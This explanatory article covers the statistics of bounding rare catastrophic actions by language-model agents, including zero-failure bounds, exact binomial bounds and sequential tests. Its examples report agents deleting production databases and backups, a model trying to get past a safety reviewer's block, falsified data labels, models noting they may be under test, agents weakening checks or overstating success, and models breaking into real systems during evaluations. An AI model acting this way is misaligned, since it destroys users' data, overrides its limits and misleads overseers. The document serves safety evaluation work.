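# How many tests it takes to bound rare catastrophic actions by language-model agents

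## Agents, episodes and failure rates

A language-model agent is a language model that uses software tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and call online services, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Companies let such agents act on live systems, where a single wrong command can do lasting damage. The damaging action may be extremely rare. An agent can finish hundreds of thousands of tasks without trouble and then erase a company's customer records on the next. Showing that such an action is rare enough is a statistical problem that other industries also face. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

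A common example is the deletion of a production database, which holds the live data that a business and its customers depend on. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted one during a freeze on code changes. Fortune (2025) reported, citing the entrepreneur who was testing the agent, that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software firm, together with its backups. It did so with a single call to the cloud provider, according to the firm's founder, cited in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Three months later Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват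 я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, described an agent on the newer Claude Opus 5 that mistook a production database for a test copy and destroyed it, with backups saving only part of the data.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent for routine work on its software, such as fixing bugs, updating libraries and changing the layout of tables. The agent's credentials allow it to delete the production database.

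### Episodes, failures and graders

An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the last action. Other writers call it a run, rollout or trajectory, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a trial. Anthropic counts both the model and its harness as part of the agent. The harness is the software that passes the model its inputs, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Putting the same model in a different harness, or giving it wider permissions, creates a different agent, so earlier test results may not apply.

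A failure is an episode that contains the catastrophic action, as the tester defined it before testing. A tester could reasonably count or exclude an episode in which the agent deletes a replica, a permission check blocks the command, or a backup restores everything within the hour. But a tester who decides after reading the results can choose a definition that excludes an inconvenient case. An episode counts as one failure even if the agent deletes three databases in it.

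The grader decides which episodes are failures. It can be a program, another model or a person. Anthropic's guide separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the coding agent, a short program can check at the end of each episode that every production table still exists. That check would miss an agent that dropped a table and then restored it from a backup, so a tester who counts such cases as failures needs a grader that also reads the command log. Graders also make mistakes, and these matter more when failures are rarer.

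The failure rate, p, is the probability that an episode drawn from deployment is a failure. Average scores reveal little about p. Rabanser and colleagues, who measured the reliability of 15 models, left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide catastrophic harm that an agent causes 1% of the time. A failure rate of one in a million is ten thousand times smaller than that.

### Why the same task can end differently

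A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input always gives the same output.

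In practice, a model at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the server groups requests into batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences occasionally change which of two close candidates the model picks. When the researchers substituted routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

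Agents magnify such differences because each action changes what the model reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. Even at temperature 0, one agent's score on the whole benchmark still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten repetitions. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the score for a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the testers reset the software to an identical state before each run.

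These experiments measured success at ordinary work, but the mechanism applies equally to disasters. When a password has expired, the coding agent may ask its user for help in nearly every run, but in one run out of thousands it may search the disk for another credential, find one with full rights and use it on the wrong database.

### Two sources of chance

An episode depends on chance through both the situation the agent meets and the random sampling of its outputs in that situation. The situation includes the instruction, the state of the code, the credentials within reach and perhaps a confusing database name. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call these two sources the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. They note that existing safety tests mostly vary the inputs and draw only one or a few outputs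 for each.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour in question. For an agent, the output is the whole chain of actions, and accidents of timing in its tools belong to the same draw. Write e(x) for the elicitation probability in situation x, and w(x) for the share of deployment episodes that begin in that situation. The failure rate is the average over situations:

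p = Σ w(x) · e(x)

Very different agents can share the same average. In the table, agents B and C never fail outside the dangerous situation.

| Agent | Share of episodes in the dangerous situation | Elicitation probability there | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| C | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

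A tester who guesses the dangerous situation for agent B will probably see a deletion within a few thousand runs. Agent A is equally likely to delete the database in every situation. Agent C always deletes it in one particular situation and never in any other, so a tester will see a failure only by staging that situation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) splits the variance of a test score along the same line, using a standard identity called the law of total variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, names the two parts data noise and prediction noise. For a result that is either a failure or not, the identity becomes:

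p(1 − p) = Var[e(x)] + E[e(x)(1 − e(x))]

Here Var[e(x)] is the variation between situations, and the remaining term is the variation from sampling within each situation, averaged over situations. The larger the share that comes from variation between situations, the less testers learn from rerunning the same ones. For agent B, that share is about 0.1%, so ten runs in each of 1,000 randomly drawn situations are almost as informative as single runs in 10,000 situations. For agent C, it is 100%, so rerunning a situation always gives the same result. Testers rarely know in advance which kind of agent they have.

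Small but non-zero elicitation probabilities seem common, at least in chat models. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models without trying to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the software chose the most probable token at every step. After 10,000 random samples per request, the Llama model had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and the Qwen model to 63.9%. One answer per request was too few to show the size of the problem or the difference between the two models. These percentages come from small open models answering text requests and do not transfer to database deletions.

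### Small rates at large scale

If one episode avoids failure with probability 1 − p, then N independent episodes all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Jones and colleagues use a more general form, 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), for a list of prompts that each have their own elicitation probability pᵢ. It reduces to the simpler formula when every episode's situation is a fresh draw from deployment, since each episode then carries the average risk p. For a failure rate of one in a million:

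| Episodes (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 7,000,000 | 7 | 99.9% |

At one million episodes a day, this agent deletes an average of one production database a day. About 37% of days pass without a deletion, so the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. About 26% of days have two or more. Using the same figures, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one harmful output by Np, which gives 1, but this approximation is accurate only when Np is far below 1.

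A million episodes a day is a realistic volume. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026), and 1.4 episodes per user per week would produce a million a day. Tests are much smaller. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the work by Jones and colleagues, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may process billions of queries a day. If a kind of failure occurs about once a day in a deployment of a million daily episodes, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 0.1% chance of containing even one.

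### Finding, estimating and bounding

Finding a failure, estimating its rate and proving that the rate is below a limit are separate tasks, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

To find a failure, a tester needs one example and may use any means to get it, such as leaving a powerful credential in plain view or rewording the instruction a thousand times. The example helps engineers repair the agent, but Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an input that provokes a failure does not by itself establish how often that failure occurs. The database deletions at Replit's customer and at PocketOS do not establish a rate either, because nobody has published the number of comparable episodes in which the database survived. An unsuccessful search does not show that the rate is low unless the tester knows how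 likely the search was to succeed.

Estimating p means producing a number close to it. Direct sampling does this by running ordinary episodes and dividing failures by episodes. The estimates are right on average, but each one will be far off if the test is much too small for the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is one in a million and the tester runs 10,000 episodes. About 99% of such tests will contain no failure and give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the rest will contain one failure and give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

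Bounding a failure rate means putting a ceiling on it. A tester who wants to show that the rate is below one in a million does not need to know whether it is one in two million or one in a trillion. The 10,000 clean episodes that gave an estimate of zero also give an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000, by a formula known as the rule of three, and only the bound can support a claim of safety. Bounding is stricter than estimating in one respect, because the procedure has to work whatever the true rate is, even when the failures occur in situations the tester did not think to check. An estimator that is usually close to the true rate but occasionally far too low can still be useful for comparing two agents, but it cannot show that an agent is below a limit unless the tester can also bound how often and how badly it errs.

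### What 95% confidence means

An upper confidence bound is a value computed from test results at a chosen confidence level, usually 95%. The method for computing a 95% bound gives a value below the true rate in at most 5% of tests. The percentage describes the method over many uses. If a thousand laboratories each test an agent and publish a 95% bound, and the assumptions behind the calculation hold, at most about fifty of the bounds will be too low, and readers won't be able to tell from the published figures which ones.

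The 95% is not the probability that any one of these agents is below its bound. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to statistical misinterpretations, rejects the corresponding reading of confidence intervals because a particular interval either contains the true value or does not. Suppose 100 agents all have failure rates just above one in a million, and each takes a test that such an agent passes 5% of the time. About five will pass and be wrongly certified, even though the procedure worked as designed. The share of certified agents that really are below the limit depends on how good the agents were to begin with, which the test does not show. Calculating the probability that one particular agent is safe also requires a prior distribution, which sets out how plausible each failure rate was before the test. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence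 intervals* goes further and argues that, without some other theory of inference, a computed interval should remain uninterpreted.

The misreading is widespread among people with statistical training. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians. They found that respondents often mistook confidence intervals for probability ranges around the true value.

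The 5% also covers only bad luck in the draw of episodes. If the test tasks lack the confusing database names that occur in real work, the grader overlooks some deletions, or the tester repeats the whole exercise until a clean result appears, the share of wrong bounds can be far above 5% even though the published confidence level is still 95%.

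## What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the company tests its coding agent on 10,000 ordinary tasks and the agent never deletes the production database. This result is possible at many failure rates, but far more likely at some than at others. If the true rate is one in 5,000, 13.5% of such 10,000-task tests would contain no deletion. At one in 1,000, only about one test in 22,000 would. The tester can therefore safely rule out a rate of one in 1,000, but not one in 5,000. The 95% upper confidence bound lies between the two, at the rate for which exactly 5% of tests would contain no deletion.

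### Deriving the rule of three

The chance that n independent episodes all avoid failure is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% bound, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10,000 clean episodes the answer is 0.0002995, or about one in 3,340. A shorter formula comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation:

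n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. At p = 0.001, for example, it is −0.0010005. Putting −p in its place gives np ≈ 2.996, and rounding up gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

Both simplifications raise the result slightly, so 3/n is never below the exact bound. The difference matters only in very small tests. After 10 clean episodes, the exact bound is 25.9% and the rule gives 30%, while after 100 they are 2.95% and 3%.

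The 5% limit on wrong bounds follows from the first equation. If the true rate is higher than the bound a clean test gives, fewer than 5% of tests at that rate come out clean.

### The rule in medicine

The rule became widely known through medicine. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) credit it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The 1983 article dealt with cases such as a surgeon's perfect record, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline with no fatal accidents.

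One of its examples concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make tissue show up on scans. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Even if the two agents were equally risky, 78% of groups of this size would have no reactions. Showing with 95% confidence that the new agent is less risky would take 1,996 patients without a reaction.

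Surgeons later made similar claims about endoscopic operations, reporting series with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients and urged doctors to apply it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explained that the rule means that after n patients without a severe reaction, three reactions among another n patients would be quite possible. Similarly, an agent that has completed 10,000 episodes without a failure might delete three databases in the next 10,000.

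The bound can mislead anyone who uses it as an estimate in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The probability that she had the disorder, which affects about one baby in 250,000, depended on the test's false-positive rate. Assuming the observed rate of zero would have made the disorder certain, while assuming the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 would have put its probability below 2%. A high false-positive rate is a cautious assumption about the test, but here it made the disorder look less likely. Winkler and colleagues estimated the probability at 5.3%, using a prior distribution based on medical experts' knowledge of the test.

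### Confidence levels and test sizes

For other confidence levels, the tester replaces 0.05 with α, the largest acceptable share of bounds that fall below the true rate. The same steps then give:

p ≈ −ln(α)/n

The numerator is 3.0 at 95% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Solving the exact equation for n gives the number of episodes without a failure needed to establish a target rate p, which is n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p), rounded up.

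| Target rate | Clean runs at 95% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 690,773 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2,995,732,273 | 4,605,170,184 | 6,907,755,276 |

Bounding the failure rate at a level ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many and makes wrong bounds fifty times rarer. At 95% confidence, a company that could run a million test episodes a day would need three days to bound the rate at one in a million and more than eight years to bound it at one in a billion.

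### When the test contains failures

A single deletion during the test doesn't make a bound impossible, but it does make the bound higher. After k failures in n episodes, the 95% bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur in exactly 5% of tests:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n episodes fail. Statisticians call the solution the exact binomial bound, or the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation is again (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

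For rare failures and large n, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer with less work. It depends only on the expected number of failures, λ = np:

e^(−λ) · Σ λ^i / i! = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

After one failure, the equation becomes e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.05. Its solution is λ ≈ 4.74, since e^(−4.74) ≈ 0.0087 and 0.0087 × 5.74 ≈ 0.05. Dividing by n gives a bound of 4.74/n. The table compares such bounds with those from the normal approximation, a common formula that is unsafe here.

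| Failures | 95% bound (Poisson) | Normal approximation | Runs needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0 | 3.00 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 2.64/n | 4.74 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 4.33/n | 6.30 million |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 5.85/n | 7.75 million |
| 10 | 16.96/n | 15.20/n | 16.96 million |

If the coding agent deletes one database in three million runs, the bound is 1.58 in a million and the company has missed its target. A test of 4.74 million runs could have met the target despite that one failure, provided the company had chosen this number before testing began. As failures accumulate, the bound moves closer to the observed rate, from 4.7 times that rate after one failure to 1.7 times after ten.

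The method is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. Its error rate is often below 5% because failures come in whole numbers. For example, if the true rate would produce an average of four failures per test, the bound is too low only when a test has no failures, which happens 1.8% of the time.

Published limits may also differ because many programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end. After n trials with no failures, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7/n, the same as a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. Readers need to know which kind of interval each report uses before they compare limits.

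The normal approximation is the textbook method for putting error bars on a percentage. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, it adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and n is the number of episodes. With no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the bound is zero no matter how many episodes the tester ran. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), an article on clinical studies, points out that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied when no adverse events occur, and that authors often report no interval in such cases.

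The approximation is also poor after a few failures, because it treats the count as varying symmetrically around its average. Small counts are lopsided because they cannot go below zero. After one failure, the formula gives a bound of 2.64/n, which is lower than the correct bound after no failures. After ten failures, its bound is still about 10% too low.

### Four conditions

These bounds hold only if the test meets four conditions, each of which enters the derivation at a particular point.

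- **The episodes are independent.** Otherwise the tester cannot multiply their probabilities to get (1 − p)^n.
- **The system stays fixed.** Every episode has the same p only if the model, harness, tools and permissions do not change during the test.
- **The test draws its episodes as deployment does.** If the test tasks are easier or safer than real work, p is the failure rate for those tasks alone.
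- **The grader makes no mistakes.** A count of zero has to mean that no deletion happened. If the grader misses half of all deletions, the correct bound after a clean test is about 6/n.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applies binomial formulas to repeated answers from language models and calls their independence a practical approximation. Shared model state or temporary server conditions could make the answers resemble one another, and the calculated uncertainty would then be too small. If a company repairs its agent after a failure, the earlier failure-free episodes do not count towards the repaired agent's bound.

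### Zeros in published tests

Published tests of AI models often report zero failures, and readers can calculate a bound on the failure rate from the number of runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) collects several examples. One comes from Schoen and colleagues (2025), who studied training against scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini with this training did no misgrading in 2,800 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.11%, or about one in 935. The bound covers only tasks like those in the evaluation, because the runs were not a random sample of the model's everyday use.

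Two tests with no failures do not show which of two models is safer, either. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens safely, and tested it on one programming task before and after the training. A set of 2,000 runs usually contained no mistakes for either version. Each version then had the same upper bound on its failure rate, 0.15%, so the comparison could not show whether the training had helped. Showing that it had helped took a few hundred thousand runs in total.

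OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test with no failures. The test involved Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex in which a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe. OpenAI built scenarios that begin just after such a block and recorded what the agent did next. Astra never tried to get around the block. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 5% of runs, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured review system.

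The 0.3% implies at least 286 runs, because no smaller test can produce a share that rounds to 0.3%. If Astra had at least as many runs as its predecessor, the bound on its failure rate is about 1% or lower. This bound applies to what Astra does after a blocked command, because every scenario began with one. The test was not a random sample of coding work, and the failure rate per deployed episode also depends on how often agents meet such blocks.

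Other zeros in the same document come with their denominators:

| Result | Number tested | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| No flags at the highest severity in simulated coding work | 54,218 tasks | 0.0055% |
| No false data labels after a warning about the harm | 20,000 runs | 0.015% |
| No successful malicious emails, counted by attempt | 2,638 attempts | 0.11% |
| No successful malicious emails, counted by chain of attempts | 100 chains | 3.0% |
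| No misaligned actions after misleading notifications | 151 tasks | 2.0% |

OpenAI reports the last result as 0.00%. The two decimal places suggest a precision of one in 10,000, but 151 tasks are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 60.

The email test on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In each chain of attempts, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote one malicious email, using the agent's responses to improve it. The attempts in a chain were variations on one idea, so they may have tended to succeed or fail together. Treating every attempt as independent gives a bound 26 times lower than counting chains. Counting chains is safer, but that bound still covers only attacks by that one attacking model.

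Apollo Research, an outside group, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. At the first rate, the second set would have contained about 34 failures, so luck cannot explain the difference. A tester who ran only the second set would have reported an upper bound on the failure rate about one-eleventh of the rate observed in the first. Neither set was a random sample of deployment. Astra also often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

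The 54,218 coding tasks come closest to real use. OpenAI took past Codex tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Severity 3, one level below the top, covers actions such as deleting data from cloud storage without the user's approval. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, a rate of 0.063%. The upper bound on that rate is 0.083%, or about one in 1,200. The tasks came from one company, and OpenAI used only those whose files and conversation it could reconstruct, so they too were not a random sample of deployment. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users.

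### Counts from real sessions and past runs

Real sessions avoid the artificial scenarios, but their failure rates still depend on whose sessions are studied. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examines about 8,600 coding-agent sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. A language model judged whether the agent in each session had weakened the checks on its work without permission or overstated its success. The judge counted a case as severe if the misconduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into production.

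The widely quoted rate of about 2% applies only to SWE-chat, where 1.9% of 4,990 sessions contained severe evasion of checks, giving an upper bound of about 2.3%. In Transluce's own traffic, the figure was 0.0% of 3,671 sessions. One case in 3,671 would also round to 0.0%, so the bound is 0.08% if there were no cases and 0.13% if there was one. Even the higher bound is far below the SWE-chat rate, so the rate for one group of users can't be used to estimate the rate for another. The sessions were real, but neither collection is a random sample of coding-agent use. Zhang also warns against comparing models, since each one handled a different, non-random subset of the sessions.

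The largest of these counts comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

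The formulas take the number of failed episodes, which was six because one of the three incidents consisted of four runs. The Poisson bound after six failures is 11.84/n, or 0.0084%. Counting the three incidents instead would have given 0.0055%.

Neither figure is a sound bound on how often Claude breaks into real systems. The four runs in the same incident were not independent, because they repeated one test, whose fictional company shared its name with a real website. Three models were involved. The runs were not a random sample of Claude's use, because Anthropic selected them for possible internet access and every prompt asked for an attack. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

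Anthropic later reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident and raised the total from six runs to seven. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case of similar severity. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million, about 2,900 times lower than six in 141,006. Most of the difference comes from the kind of transcripts added, because fewer than 2% of them showed enough sign of internet access for the scan to flag them for closer review.

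Anthropic also built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of the incidents, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The rate in the original review was therefore probably low more because the tests rarely put a model in this position than because the model behaved safely when they did.

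## From deployment volume to a test plan

The target rate of one in a million used so far is an example. A company planning a real test must choose its own target, which it can derive from the harm it will tolerate over some period and the number of episodes its agent will run in that period.

### From tolerable harm to a target rate

Suppose the coding agent runs a million episodes a day, or 365 million a year, and the company accepts a 5% chance of losing any production database during the year. The target rate is the value of p that solves:

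1 − (1 − p)^365,000,000 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.95)/365,000,000, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is one failure in 7.1 billion episodes. Under the zero-failure formula, it takes about 21 billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this target. At a million test runs a day, that would take 58 years.

| Harm tolerated | Target rate | Clean runs at 95% | Duration at a million runs a day |
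|---|---|---|---|
| One failure a day on average | 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 3 days |
| One failure a year on average | 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | 3 years |
| 10% chance of any failure in a year | 1 in 3.5 billion | 10.4 billion | 28 years |
| 5% chance of any failure in a year | 1 in 7.1 billion | 21.3 billion | 58 years |
| 1% chance of any failure in a year | 1 in 36 billion | 109 billion | 298 years |

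For the 5% target, the test needs about 58 times as many runs as the agent will perform in the year, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4. This ratio is the same at any volume. A small firm whose agent runs 100 episodes a day needs a per-episode target of only one in 712,000 to keep its yearly risk at 5%, and 2.1 million clean runs would establish it.

A company can also relax the target by making each failure less harmful. If backups would restore the database after nine deletions in ten, and the company cares only about permanent loss, it can accept ten times as many deletions and needs a tenth as many test runs. It must then show that the backups work that often after this kind of deletion. The agent at PocketOS erased the backups in the same call as the database, so a recovery rate measured after ordinary disk faults would have been misleading.

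Other industries set their targets in the same way. Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied it to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years and found about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They considered the limit reasonable given the size of the fleet and the many critical systems in each aircraft, even though it looks excessive for a single aeroplane. They also described the opposite approach, which British nuclear regulators used at the time. Under their guidelines, the regulators never accepted a claim that safety software had a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, so plant designers had to add separate safety mechanisms to reach a stricter overall target.

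### The chance that a good agent passes

The 95% confidence level limits how often an agent whose failure rate is too high passes the test, but a company also needs to know how often the test would reject an acceptable one. If the test allows no failures in n runs, an agent with failure rate p passes with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small.

The standard test for a failure rate of one in a million requires three million runs with no failures. An agent whose true rate is one in ten million is ten times safer than the target, but it passes only 74% of the time, since e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74. An agent twice as safe as the target passes 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent must have a rate of about one in 58 million, or 58 times safer than the target. This factor also appears in the yearly calculation because both compare the rate that gives a 5% chance of no failures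 with the rate that gives a 95% chance.

Allowing a few failures makes an agent whose failure rate is below the target more likely to pass. The tester picks the number of allowed failures in advance and lengthens the test so that an agent exactly at the target still passes only 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Pass rate at 1 in 2 million | Pass rate at 1 in 10 million | Safety factor needed to pass 95% of the time |
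|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 22% | 74% | 58 |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 31% | 92% | 13 |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 39% | 97% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 46% | 99% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 16.96 million | 77% | over 99.9% | 2.8 |

Allowing one failure instead of none brings the largest gain. It makes the test 58% longer but cuts the required safety factor from 58 to 13. The best choice depends on how safe the company expects its agent to be. If engineers believe the failure rate is near one in a billion, the agent will almost always pass the zero-failure test, which costs the least. If they believe it is one in two million, the agent will fail even the test that allows ten failures about a quarter of the time, and the money may be better spent on making the agent safer.

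### Repeating a test and looking early

The 5% error rate applies to one test with a fixed plan. Suppose an agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing. If the company repeats the test until the agent passes and publishes only the last result, the chance of a pass within five attempts is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Within 14 attempts it is 51%. The company may not see this as repetition if it changes the agent's prompt slightly between attempts, but if the change doesn't affect the failure rate, each attempt still gives the agent another 5% chance of passing.

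A company that wants to allow five attempts can run each at 99% confidence. The five 1% risks of error then add up to at most 5%, but each attempt needs 4.6 million clean runs instead of three million.

Extending a test after seeing its results causes a similar error. A tester might plan three million runs with no failures allowed, see one deletion, and extend the test to 4.74 million runs, where one failure is allowed. Each plan has a 5% error rate when used alone, but switching from the first to the second gives an agent at the limit two ways to pass and raises its chance of passing to 7.6%. A further extension to 6.30 million runs, with two failures allowed, raises it to 9.4%. If the tester could keep extending the test indefinitely, such an agent would be certain to pass, because its failure count would at some point be low enough by chance.

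Testers can stop early and reject an agent once the number of failures exceeds the limit, because no later result can change the verdict.

### A sequential test

Some methods let the tester check the results after every run and stop as soon as they are good enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. It compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. One is the limit, here one in a million, and the other is the lower rate the company hopes its agent has achieved, here one in ten million.

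After n runs with k failures, the probability of the results at the better rate divided by their probability at the limit is approximately:

R = (1/10)^k · e^(0.9n/1,000,000)

Every clean run raises R slightly, because the safer agent is more likely to produce one. Every failure divides R by ten, because an agent at the limit is ten times as likely to fail as the safer agent. The agent being tested passes as soon as R reaches 20.

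The threshold of 20 keeps the error rate at or below 5% however often the tester checks R. For an agent exactly at the limit, the slow increases and sudden drops balance, so the average of R over many possible tests stays at 1. R is never negative, so if it reached 20 in more than one test in twenty and testers stopped there, the average would exceed 1, which is impossible. Agents above the limit fail more often, so they are even less likely to pass.

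Solving R = 20 for n gives the length of the test. With no failures, the agent passes after 3.33 million runs, 11% more than in the fixed test. Each failure adds 2.56 million runs, so the agent passes at 5.89 million with one failure and at 8.45 million with two. An agent whose true rate is one in ten million always passes eventually, after 4.47 million runs on average. The fixed test with one allowed failure takes slightly longer and wrongly rejects such an agent 8% of the time.

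The company must choose both rates before it starts. If the true rate is between them, the test can be very long, and an agent with a true rate above about one in 2.6 million may never pass. The company can set a maximum length or give up at any time, since neither makes a wrong pass more likely.

### Repairs and new versions

A company that sees its agent delete a database will usually repair the agent before testing it further. It can then discard the earlier results and start a new test, which is valid if it reports only on the repaired agent and tests it once. But if the repair has no effect and the company restarts after every failure, it is repeating the test until the agent passes.

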